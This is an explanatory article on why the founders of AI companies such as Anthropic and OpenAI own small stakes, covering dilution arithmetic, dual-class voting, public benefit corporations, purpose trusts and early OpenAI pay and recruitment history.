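# Why the founders of AI companies own so little of them, and what that means for accountability

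## Shares, votes and legal forms: the background

OpenAI and Anthropic are the American companies that make the AI systems ChatGPT and Claude. Their leaders own small percentages of them, and neither company has the legal structure of an ordinary business. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has no direct stake in it. He confirmed this in an interview published in October 2026, mentioning only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, a firm that backs start-ups (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026), Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold 12.6% of its shares. Yet they hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders.

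An eighth of Anthropic was worth $138.9 billion at $83 a share, the price at which the company first sold stock to the public in November 2026. Percentage, dollar value and votes are separate measures of a person's position in a company, and a low figure on one is a poor guide to the other two.

### Shares, options and dilution

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It normally carries a vote at shareholders' meetings and a claim on a proportionate part of the company's profits and sale value. A person's economic stake is the size of that claim. Control is the power to decide what the company does. It usually comes from votes, though some people and bodies have it through board seats or a right to appoint directors.

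Shareholders usually control a company indirectly, by electing a board of directors. The board hires the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approves the largest decisions. Under the usual voting rules, a holder of 51% of the votes can fill every board seat, even if one other shareholder holds the remaining 49%. A chief executive who owns no shares can run a company for as long as its board agrees.

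Young companies pay their staff partly in shares, usually with conditions. Under vesting, an employee earns an award in instalments by staying, often over four years, and forfeits the unearned part on leaving. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed now, so it pays off only if the share price rises above that price. Since options and unvested awards may well become shares, investors often quote ownership percentages on a fully diluted basis, which counts every share that could exist.

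An ownership figure can change a lot depending on the basis used to calculate it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, held 14.6% of the shares at the time of the public sale. Amazon also holds notes, which are loans that can convert into shares. If it converted all of them, it would have 23.6%, though a cap on its stake currently prevents this.

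When a company issues new shares to somebody else, each existing owner's percentage falls, which is called dilution. Dilution doesn't necessarily make the existing owners poorer, because the buyer pays the company for the new shares, and a smaller fraction of a richer company can be worth more.

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which investors can trade them on a stock exchange. Anthropic's IPO offered 980 million shares, of which the company sold about 956 million and existing shareholders sold the other 24 million or so (Anthropic, 2026). The company's shares were new, so selling them raised roughly $79 billion for Anthropic, before fees, and diluted everyone who already owned stock. The shareholders who sold received about $2 billion, and their sales reduced their own percentages but diluted nobody else. Trading on the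 exchange also passes existing shares from one investor to another. Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the price rose to $88.91 by the second day's close without changing what Anthropic had raised.

### How votes come apart from money

The founder of an invented company, Larch, begins with all of its 1 million shares. An investor pays $1 million for 250,000 new shares. Larch now has 1.25 million shares worth $4 each, and the founder's stake has dropped from 100% to 80% and is worth $4 million. Years later, after many more sales of new shares, Larch has 10 million shares worth $1,000 each. The founder still has the original million, which is now 10% of the company and worth $1 billion. If the staff hold 500,000 unexercised options, the founder's fully diluted stake is 9.5%.

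With one vote per share, the other holders can outvote the founder nine to one. If Larch had instead attached ten votes to each of the founder's shares, the founder would have 10 million votes against 9 million, or 52.6%, and would choose the board. Larch could get the same result by selling outsiders shares without votes. If 8.1 million of the 9 million outside shares are non-voting, the founder has 1 million votes against 900,000, again 52.6%. The control gap, which is a holder's share of the votes minus their share of the economic value, is 42.6 percentage points in both cases.

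Larch could go further and give the founder one special share that has no claim on profits and always counts for 50.1% of the vote. The founder could then sell all their ordinary shares, leaving them with no economic stake, and still win shareholder votes. But if Larch's charter lets a separate body name three of its five directors, the founder fills only two seats however the shareholders vote.

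Real companies use all of these devices. Technology founders often keep extra votes to protect themselves from shareholder pressure, and The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* gives Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Evan Spiegel at Snap as examples. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which bought his AI company xAI in February 2026, has Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts Musk's share of the votes after the IPO at about 82.4%. Musk's position also rests on the Class B holders' right to elect directors. CII (2026), an association of pension funds and other large investors, objected in a letter to SpaceX that these holders would elect 51% of the directors for as long as a single Class B share existed.

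Anthropic has a special share for its founders, a separate body that elects most of its board, and non-voting stock held mainly by business partners such as Amazon and Google. It has no ten-vote shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, calls the arrangement "novel".

### The non-profit

An ordinary company belongs to its shareholders, and its directors owe legal duties to the company and those shareholders. If directors breach their duties, a shareholder can sue on the company's behalf, which is called a derivative suit. In Delaware, where most large American companies register, the general corporation law sets no minimum shareholding for such a suit, as Open Casebook notes. Each legal form below changes part of this arrangement.

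A non-profit has no owners. It can earn money, but it may not distribute profits to the people who run it, and it generally has to spend its revenue and assets on its purpose, according to *Charities Regulation 101* by the National Association of Attorneys General, whose members are the chief legal officers of the American states. It has no shares to sell to raise capital, so its founder also starts with no stake that could later grow.

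A charity's directors owe the familiar duties of care and loyalty to the charity's purposes. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties.

In a private trust, the beneficiaries can watch the people who manage the money and sue them. A charity for the poor, for example, has no particular person in that position. Common-law courts therefore let the attorney general represent the public as the ultimate beneficiary, according to The ALI Adviser. NAAG's *State Attorneys General Powers and Responsibilities* (2021) traces this authority to the English courts of chancery and finds that, although state laws vary, all of them let the attorney general protect charitable assets.

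Courts and charities can treat other plaintiffs very differently from an attorney general. In the Delaware case *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, the parties disagreed about whether a single trustee or an executive committee should run the institute. The institute conceded that the attorney general could go to court over its administration, but it asked the court to dismiss a private plaintiff's claim for lack of standing, the legal right to bring the case.

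Attorneys general also supervise the conversion of health care non-profits into businesses, which gives some precedent for their role at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the company spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before restructuring in October 2025. The public's protection here depends on a few state offices with many other duties. A citizen who thinks a charity has strayed from its purpose can complain to them but usually cannot sue.

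### The public benefit corporation

Shareholders own a public benefit corporation and can receive profits from it, as with any other company, but its directors have different duties. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the board to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's stated public benefit is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

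Section 365 of the statute makes that obligation to the public much weaker than it sounds. A director has no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, so the duties still run to the company and its shareholders. A balancing decision also satisfies those duties if the director was informed, had no conflict of interest and did not make a choice that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", so a court does not decide whether the board struck the right balance.

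Section 367 allows only shareholders who own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares to bring the case. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Customers, employees without stock and members of the public cannot use this route.

For companies of this size, a stock market listing greatly lowers the threshold. Lichtenberg's figures imply that Anthropic had a little over 13 billion shares after its IPO, so 2% of them would have cost about $22 billion at $83 each. Because Anthropic is now listed on Nasdaq, around 24,100 shares, worth about $2 million, are enough. OpenAI is not listed. Its 2025 restructuring valued it at roughly $500 billion, so 2% would cost about $10 billion even at that older valuation. As the statute is worded, the threshold is based on shares rather than votes, so Amazon and Google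 could meet it with stock that gives them no say in electing directors.

It is unclear whether anyone would sue for more caution. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told *Time* in 2024 that the form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to enforce the mission in court. He said the form would make it harder for shareholders to sue a board that put safety ahead of profit. *Amoral Drift* reports a doubt about even that benefit, because courts already defer to ordinary boards' business decisions when they are careful and free of conflicts of interest. Scholars disagree about how much the form adds. At the least, it lets directors give up some profit for the mission with less fear of a lawsuit, but it gives outsiders very little power to make unwilling directors do so.

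The statute requires the board to report to shareholders at least every two years on its objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, and the results. The board need not publish the report unless the company's charter or bylaws require it to.

### The purpose trust

In an ordinary trust, a person called the settlor hands property to trustees, who hold it for named beneficiaries. The beneficiaries can sue if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust has a declared aim instead of beneficiaries, and the aim need not be charitable. The trustees hold legal title to the property, but they owe their duties to the aim and may use the property only for it. The property can be almost anything, including shares that carry votes but no right to money.

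Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust of this kind. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that has no claim on profits but lets it elect a majority of the board. Israel told Time that these directors owe duties to Anthropic's shareholders like any other director. The trust's power to elect them does not make them its agents.

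Without beneficiaries, someone else has to hold the trustees to the trust's purpose. Delaware's provision on purpose trusts, which Counsel Stack reproduces, gives this job to an "enforcer" appointed by the trust's terms or, if they name no one, by the state's Court of Chancery. Someone with an interest in the purpose can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, but a "general public interest" does not qualify. The terms can also give one person the exclusive right to sue, an option that a Delaware bill summarised by Plural Policy wrote into the statute.

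The settlor has a large say in who, if anyone, will challenge the trustees. For the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic's legal advisers have named the company and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough as those who can do so. *Amoral Drift* describes this as odd for a body whose task is to restrain the profit motive. Shareholders might well sue trustees who damage the company, but they have little reason to sue trustees who allow a strategy that is profitable and unsafe.

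### Who appoints the board at four companies

These legal forms can be combined. At OpenAI, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls a public benefit corporation, while at Anthropic, a purpose trust elects most of a public benefit corporation's board. Google DeepMind and SpaceX use neither arrangement. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also has ten-vote shares. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of Alphabet's votes through those shares.

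| Company | Legal form | Who appoints the board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under the control of a non-profit | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director and can replace any of them at any time |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, with a purpose trust holding special voting stock | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the general shareholder vote, in which the founders have 50.1%, elects three |
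| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation | Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board, with Page and Brin holding most of the votes |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Ordinary for-profit corporation, registered in Texas | Class B shareholders elect a majority and all shareholders together elect the rest; Musk has the votes to decide both |

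## How little the founders own, and why

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns roughly 240 million shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, tabulated the exact counts from the company's October 2026 registration statement. Tom Brown, the chief compute officer, had the most at 244.2 million, and Sam McCandlish, the chief architect, had the fewest at 231.8 million. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, came sixth. Each total includes 2,185,400 options and 639,500 restricted stock units, which become shares as they vest.

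The founders sold a little of this in the IPO. *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that each sold about 3.38 million shares for around $280 million and kept between 237 million and 241 million. That range implies a higher count for McCandlish than the October filing gave. Seven sales of 3.38 million shares add up to about the 23.6 million that Anthropic says existing shareholders sold in total, so the seven founders seem to have been the only existing shareholders who sold.

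### Why the same stake can be 1.4% or 1.8%

Anthropic's seven founders together hold 12.6% of the company, or about 1.8% each, but *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) puts each founder's stake between 1.4% and 1.5%. Both figures come from dividing nearly the same holdings by different totals.

The 12.6% is a share of the outstanding stock, meaning the shares that already exist. Zinner explains that the prospectus counted the stock as it would stand after the IPO and a $26 billion private sale of non-voting shares to seven technology companies. That count excluded 147 million extra shares that the underwriters, the banks running the offering, had an option to buy. Anthropic (2026) announced at the closing that the underwriters had bought all of them, which lowers the founders' combined share to about 12.5%.

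Gerut's lower figure matches a fully diluted total that Lichtenberg calculated from the filing. Anthropic had put 846.8 million shares into a new Public Benefit Fund and described them as 5% of its fully diluted shares at the end of June, assuming Amazon converted all its notes. That implies a total of about 16.9 billion shares. The November sales added about 1.4 billion new shares, so a current fully diluted percentage would be lower still.

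| What the total includes | Total shares | Stake of a founder with 240 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outstanding after the IPO and private sale | 13.25 billion | 1.81% |
| The same, with the underwriters' extra shares | 13.4 billion | 1.79% |
| Fully diluted, end of June 2026 | 16.9 billion | 1.42% |
| Fully diluted, plus the new shares sold in November | about 18.4 billion | about 1.3% |

The outstanding figure is the better measure of what a founder owns today.

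The dollar value is the same on either basis, because it depends only on the number of shares and their price. At the $83 offer price, 240 million shares are worth about $19.9 billion. Anthropic's stock closed at around $97 on its first day of trading and $88.91 on its second, so the value of a founder's shares fell from about $23.3 billion to $21.3 billion in a day, while the percentage the founder owned stayed the same.

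Amazon and Google each own more of the company than its founders do together. Lichtenberg puts Amazon's stake at 1.94 billion shares (14.6%), worth about $161 billion at the offer price, and Google's at 1.77 billion (13.4%), worth about $147 billion. The founders together own 1.67 billion shares.

Before the filing, outsiders could only estimate what the founders owned. In May 2026, NDTV reported a Bloomberg estimate that each founder owned less than 1% and was worth $8 billion. At the price investors paid that spring, $58.90 a share after adjusting for a later share split, 240 million shares were worth about $14.1 billion.

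Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since its founding, and people often call him a co-founder, but the company's definition of the term excludes him and the filing's ownership table omits him. Every figure for "the founders" therefore covers seven people and leaves out whatever Mann holds.

### The arithmetic of dilution

For a founder who neither buys nor sells, the combined effect of several share issues is:

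**final stake = starting stake × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₙ)**

Each *d* is the dilution from one share issue, which is the number of new shares divided by the total number of shares after the issue. In a funding round, this equals the money raised divided by the post-money valuation, which is the value investors put on the company including the new money.

In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. The dilution was 65/965, or 6.7%, so an existing shareholder kept 93.3% of their previous percentage. The round Anthropic (2025) announced in September 2025 raised $13 billion at $183 billion, a dilution of 7.1%. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the March 2025 round raised $3.5 billion at $61.5 billion, a dilution of 5.7%.

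The table below follows one founder's stake from an equal seven-way split to the IPO. The rows marked "assumed" use invented round numbers that bring the result close to the real one. The other rows use the actual sums.

| Step | Dilution | One founder's stake afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven equal shares | none | 14.3% |
| Shares for staff (assumed) | 20% | 11.4% |
| Five early investments (assumed) | 25% each | 2.7% |
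| March 2025 round | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| September 2025 round | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| February 2026 round (assumed) | 8% | 2.2% |
| May 2026 round | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| November 2026 IPO and private sale | 10.6% | 1.8% |

The last row is not evidence, because the assumptions were chosen to produce it, but the earlier rows can be compared with estimates from the time. One estimate in early 2025 was that each founder owned more than 2%. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) cited a Forbes estimate that each founder had $3.7 billion. If Forbes used the $183 billion valuation from the previous September, each owned about 2.0%, somewhat less than the 2.4% in the table. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) cites a person close to Anthropic as saying that Amodei owned roughly 2% in August 2026, which agrees with the table.

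The recent rounds shrank the founders' percentages less than the earlier ones did. From March 2025 to the IPO, Anthropic raised around $200 billion, counting only rounds with known sums, and in the table a founder's stake falls by about a third over that period. Most of the drop from 14.3% came earlier. The table leaves out any shares Anthropic has issued to staff since 2025, so a founder's true stake at the start of that year may have been higher than 2.7%.

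The share price explains why the founders own so little. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic over several years, for its 14.6% stake and its convertible notes. Investors in the IPO paid $93.5 billion for 8.4%. A dollar raised while a company is young dilutes its founders far more than a dollar raised at a trillion-dollar valuation.

### Seven founders with equal stakes

Dilution reduced the founders' combined stake from the whole company to about an eighth of it. Splitting that eighth equally among seven people reduced each founder's stake by a similar factor.

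The 12.6% that Anthropic's seven founders hold as a group would not look small if one person held it. Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff (2024), in *Why investors want startup founders to own equity*, quote the pay consultant Jody Thelander, who put the median stake at around 6.5% for male founders who had raised more than $90 million. Two founders splitting 12.6% equally would each hold 6.3%, close to that median. The comparison is rough, because few companies in any such sample will have raised anything like Anthropic's billions, and the seven hold nearer 10% on a fully diluted basis. Still, it suggests that the founders kept a fairly ordinary stake as a group, and that the number of people sharing it explains much of why each person's stake is unusually small.

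The equal split was Amodei's decision. On Stripe co-founder John Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint, Amodei recalled that nearly everyone had called seven co-founders "a disaster" and predicted infighting, and that people were even more negative about giving them all the same equity. Amodei's reasons were that several of the seven had known each other or worked together for years, and that a larger group of people who share the company's values can preserve them as the company grows.

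The data company Databricks also had seven founders and did not split its shares equally. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, argues in Stanford eCorner's *How to Split Equity* (2024) that it should have, because weighing up who did what in the early days wastes time and causes conflict.

Founders who start as equals usually end up with unequal holdings as the company ties pay to each person's position, the consultant Robin Ferracone told Gerut. Anthropic has avoided this so far. Its filing commits it to equal pay for all the co-founders, and Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, receive the same salary, which rose to $1.4 million in July 2026. That year each also received about 1.4 million options and 2.9 million restricted stock units. The filing discloses only their pay, but the other five co-founders hold identical numbers of options and units that are about to vest,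 so they probably got the same awards.

Those grants add less than 2% to a holding of 240 million shares, and most will vest only over several years. They offset very little of the dilution from a single large funding round.

### The cost of training, and of the people who do it

Anthropic sold so much of itself because training AI models is expensive, and each new model has tended to cost far more than the one before. In a simplified example Amodei gave Collison, a company trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024, while spending $1 billion on the next model. That model earns $2 billion in 2025, while the company spends $10 billion on its successor.

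Each model in the example earns back twice its cost, but the company still reports losses of $100 million, then $800 million, then $8 billion. As long as each new model costs ten times as much as the last, revenue from the last one cannot pay for it, and the company has to find the difference elsewhere. One way is to sell shares, which dilutes the founders each time.

Anthropic's real accounts differ from this example because it has raised money well ahead of spending it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by the time of its October filing, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. The November sales added about $117 billion after fees.

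Anthropic still has large computing bills to pay. Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power. Zinner, using the final prospectus, puts the company's total commitments at about $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. The founders have given up much of their share of the company to pay for machines that it has ordered but not yet used.

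Stock awards to staff also dilute founders, though the company receives work for them instead of cash. The Information reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay came to $4.4 billion in one year, more than five times the year before and 119% of its revenue. Such pay typically doesn't reduce a private company's cash flow, so founders and investors tend to worry about it less than they would about salaries of the same size, even though it later leaves them with smaller percentages of the company.

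At Anthropic, much of this dilution has yet to happen. The fully diluted share count for June is about 3.7 billion higher than the number of shares outstanding after the IPO. Amazon's unconverted notes account for around 1.5 billion of that, and staff options and unvested awards probably make up most of the rest. As employees exercise their options and their awards vest, the founders' share of the outstanding stock will fall gradually from 1.8% towards the fully diluted figure.

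The Public Benefit Fund is a smaller and more unusual source of dilution. Anthropic gave it 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Unlike a funding round, a gift of stock brings in no cash, so it reduces both the percentage that other shareholders own and the value of their stakes.

### Altman's refusal

Dilution can make a stake very small but never zero, because every factor in the formula is positive. It therefore cannot explain why Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI.

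Part of the reason is that OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, so its founders had no shares to divide. But it later created a for-profit arm, and some of the founders now have large stakes. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, put his at around $7 billion.

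The percentages those sums represent depend on OpenAI's valuation, which was about $500 billion in October 2025. NDTV reported that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in May 2026 with a valuation of $965 billion. If OpenAI's value at the time of the trial was between those two figures, Brockman owned between 3% and 6% of the company and Sutskever between 0.7% and 1.4%. Brockman's stake was worth more than any Anthropic founder's stake at the IPO price six months later.

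So Altman could have had equity, and for years he presented his lack of it as a sign of his motives. In 2023 he told a Senate hearing that he had none and said, "I do this because I love it."

In September 2024, news reports suggested that this was about to change. Goldman and colleagues recount that OpenAI was considering a new corporate structure and a 7% grant to Altman, which would have been worth $10.5 billion at the $150 billion valuation then under discussion. Altman denied at a staff meeting that any such grant was coming. A person familiar with the matter said that investors were "pushing hard" for him to take a stake and that he was resisting. According to this person, Altman thought that investors who did not understand the "intrinsic motivation" of reaching helpful AI sooner should not invest. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, confirmed that the board had discussed giving Altman equity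 but said it had made no decision and considered no specific figures.

Investors had reason to push for Altman to take equity, since they generally want a chief executive to gain and lose along with them. Karthee Madasamy, a venture capitalist, said that a founder in Altman's position would typically still have 7% or more, and that it was odd for him to have none. A former OpenAI employee thought taking equity would be awkward for Altman, who had long used his lack of it as a sign of the company's good intentions. The former employee guessed that he was waiting for the new structure to settle before accepting an offer.

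If so, the offer never led to a stake. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, at a valuation that would have made 7% worth about $35 billion. A year later, Altman still had only a small indirect interest through Y Combinator, which he once ran.

*Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) summarises a *Vanity Fair* interview in which Altman called his decision to go without equity a mistake. He had found it was a "big trust-destroying thing", because most people do not think about the world that way. He said that he had once been very motivated by money but there was nothing more he wanted to buy, and that he wished he had simply taken the stock.

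The interviewer asked whether Altman did the job for power instead. Altman replied that this "would be closer to true", and said he wanted the most interesting and most impactful job in the world and a chance to leave a mark. His explanations have moved from love of the work in 2023 towards influence in 2026, though both could be true and nobody else can check either. He could also afford to refuse equity. Goldman and colleagues note that he already had a sizeable fortune, partly from Y Combinator and from Loopt, a social networking company he founded.

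### Founders who kept more

Mark Zuckerberg owned 28.2% of Facebook when it filed for its IPO, according to Goldman and colleagues. That is more than twice what Anthropic's seven founders hold between them. Weinberg and Pau report that his economic stake in the company, now called Meta, has since fallen below 15%, though he still holds more than 50% of the votes. They describe Amodei's 2% as one of the smallest stakes of any founder and chief executive taking a company public in recent decades.

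Musk's position at SpaceX shows that a founder can keep a large stake even when the company raises huge sums. SpaceX initially raised $75 billion in its June 2026 IPO, a record until Anthropic's. In the months before, it gave Musk two awards totalling 1.3 billion restricted shares, which he earns only if SpaceX hits milestones for its market value. One award also depends on a human colony on Mars, and the other on data centres in space.

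Gerut estimates that the two awards could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion if Musk meets every target. That is nearly five times the combined value of the seven Anthropic founders' holdings at the IPO price. Musk may never receive most of it, since the targets include a Mars colony. But the awards show how a board can reverse a founder's dilution by issuing him new shares, which dilutes the other shareholders. Anthropic's founders have also received new awards, but these were far smaller and the same size for each founder.

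### The 80% pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, Fortune reported in January 2026. Amodei had just published a letter warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", and cited Musk's fortune of nearly $700 billion as a sign of how concentrated wealth already was.

Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the promise more narrowly, as 80% of each founder's personal Anthropic equity. The difference is small for now, but a pledge on all their wealth would also cover other assets, including what remains of the $280 million each made selling shares in the IPO.

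The founders made their pledges publicly, but Anthropic's filing states that the pledges are voluntary and not legally binding.

A founder with 240 million shares who keeps the pledge would give away 192 million, worth about $15.9 billion at the offer price. The remaining 48 million would be worth about $4 billion before tax and make up 0.36% of the outstanding stock. Together, the seven founders would give away about $111 billion and keep about $28 billion. They would still hold a majority of the general shareholder vote, because that majority comes from a separate share that has no economic value.

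Amodei has begun to fulfill his pledge. The October filing lists 4.6 million shares that he has moved into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. He no longer owns those shares, but he still votes them under proxy agreements. At $83 each, they are worth about $380 million, a little over 2% of what his pledge would require.

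## How ownership and mission were used to recruit researchers

A researcher choosing between AI companies cannot observe the founders' motives. Any founder can claim to put safety ahead of money, but giving up a stake worth millions is harder to fake. Economists call this a costly signal, which is convincing only if someone without the right motives would find it too expensive to copy.

### When giving up money is convincing

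Suppose some founders are mission-minded and others are not. Both kinds benefit if researchers believe they care about the mission, because good people will then join for less pay. But mission-minded founders mind losing money less, because they might have given most of it away anyway.

Let *G* be the money a founder gives up and *B* the value to the founder of being believed. A mission-minded founder values a dollar of personal wealth at *m*, and a money-minded founder values it at a higher figure, *s*. The sacrifice separates the two when:

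**m × G < B < s × G**

When the condition holds, the sacrifice is worthwhile for a founder motivated by the mission (the left half) but a bad deal for one motivated by money (the right half).

Say that being believed is worth $40 million to either founder, that *m* is 20 cents and that *s* is a full dollar.

| Money given up | Cost to a mission-minded founder | Cost to a money-minded founder | Who would do it |
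| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $30 million | $6 million | $30 million | Both |
| $100 million | $20 million | $100 million | Only the mission-minded founder |
| $250 million | $50 million | $250 million | Neither |

If a founder sacrifices anywhere between $40 million and $200 million, researchers can tell which kind of founder they are dealing with. They can't tell from a smaller sacrifice, because both kinds would make it.

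The signal also fails if the founder profits from the sacrifice. A founder who gives up half of a $200 million stake, and whose new recruits then triple the value of the other half, ends up with $300 million. A founder motivated by money would make the same trade. AI companies' valuations can rise tenfold in a year or two, so giving away shares to attract talent can be profitable.

A deeper problem is that the test sorts people by how much they care about money rather than safety. Someone who mainly wants influence or prestige also has a low *m* and passes just as easily. Altman's co-founders at OpenAI had this problem in 2017, when none of them yet had shares in it. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement because "we don't understand your cost function", and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

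Finally, the founder has to choose the loss and actually bear it. Dilution shrinks the stake of every founder who raises money, so a small stake alone is weak evidence of their motives. A non-binding pledge, such as the Anthropic founders' promise to give away 80% of their wealth, costs them little until they give the money. Refusing equity is also a smaller sacrifice for someone who is already rich.

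OpenAI's founders tried using low pay to sort recruits by the same logic. An employer that offers an important mission and a modest salary will put off people who mostly want money, so those who accept show that money isn't their main motive.

### OpenAI's offer to researchers

In May 2015 Altman suggested to Musk that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, while the people working on it would get "startup-like compensation if it works". The proposal appears in *OpenAI email archives*, a LessWrong reader's compilation of the founders' early emails, which became public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts.

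A month later Altman had a more careful plan. Researchers would receive a competitive salary and shares in Y Combinator, so their financial gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build". Y Combinator owns pieces of many start-ups, so its value would not depend much on whether the lab released a particular AI system. Altman thought this would remove some of the conflict between safety and profit. That November, Musk wrote that Y Combinator stock on top of a non-profit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives", and that an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it would probably be better.

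The founders went ahead with the non-profit. Brockman sent out offer letters with a salary of $175,000 and wanted a public announcement that would appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent". In his draft, Musk admitted that the pay was low compared with what others would offer, and hoped that the goal and the structure were "what matters most to the best in the field". Altman kept both statements in his version, but OpenAI cut the one about pay before publishing.

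On the day of OpenAI's launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone on the team. He asked Musk whether he could raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He thought the mission motivated them all, but that more money would be "a good signal" that OpenAI would look after them. Brockman later recorded that OpenAI had raised every founding salary by $100,000 the day after the launch and asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

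Openness was also part of OpenAI's pitch to researchers. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing AI research freely could make the world less safe. Sutskever replied to his colleagues that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and perhaps the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, answering "Yup" to Sutskever's email.

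Researchers who came for the open science were therefore drawn by a policy that their leaders already expected to end. The founders did not hide this completely. That March, Brockman proposed telling *Wired* that giving research away was best for now but might not be later, though his proposed answer didn't mention recruitment.

### How large the pay cuts were

In February 2016, Brockman sent Musk a list of what other companies were paying or offering the people OpenAI wanted. OpenAI was then giving its founding team $275,000 a year and 0.25% of Y Combinator's stock. New recruits got $175,000 and a target bonus of $125,000, which they could take as Y Combinator or SpaceX shares.

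| Researcher | Other employer | Yearly pay there, according to Brockman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| John Schulman | DeepMind | $250,000 |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google | $765,000, mostly in stock |
| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook | $800,000, much of it in stock |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Facebook | about $1.25 million, offered verbally |

These figures are the best evidence that the mission itself attracted people, because they measure how much pay recruits gave up to join. Zaremba joined the founding team for a small fraction of the pay Facebook had mentioned. Schulman's case is much weaker evidence, because OpenAI was paying at least as much as DeepMind had offered him, though he thought he could have negotiated DeepMind up to $300,000.

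OpenAI also lost candidates over low pay, or risked losing them. Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about taking a pay cut of more than 60%. Goodfellow had said money was not his main concern, though he wanted to be able to buy a house in the Bay Area. Brockman thought OpenAI might already have lost an intern over pay.

Brockman asked Musk whether they should hold firm and tell Tulloch to come only if he was excited enough to accept the pay cut. Musk replied, "Let's go higher", and added that he was fine with any amount needed to bring in the best people. He had drafted the line about low pay less than three months earlier, but he no longer treated low pay as a useful filter.

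### Paying staff in OpenAI's own shares

By 2017 the founders thought a non-profit would struggle to pay for the computers they needed. Brockman and Sutskever believed one data centre would cost around $100 million. Altman saw a definite path to only tens of millions in donations, while the other two thought hundreds of millions were possible.

They spent that summer negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company. Notes by Shivon Zilis, who passed messages between the two sides, record a worry that the proposed employee share pool was too small. The notes also credit Sutskever with having in effect contributed millions by giving up what he could have earned at Google.

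That September, Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions. They had not challenged Musk's demand for control because they thought their own equity was "good enough, so why worry?" Sutskever had turned down a fortune to join a non-profit, but less than two years later the prospect of shares had affected his judgement on the question he considered most important. Turning down money shows what someone was willing to give up at the time, but their priorities can change when new money is on offer.

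The talks collapsed and OpenAI remained a non-profit. According to a timeline OpenAI published during the lawsuit, Musk told the others in December 2018 to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". In March 2019 OpenAI announced a capped-profit company inside the non-profit. Investors and staff could earn returns up to a fixed limit, and anything above it would go to the non-profit.

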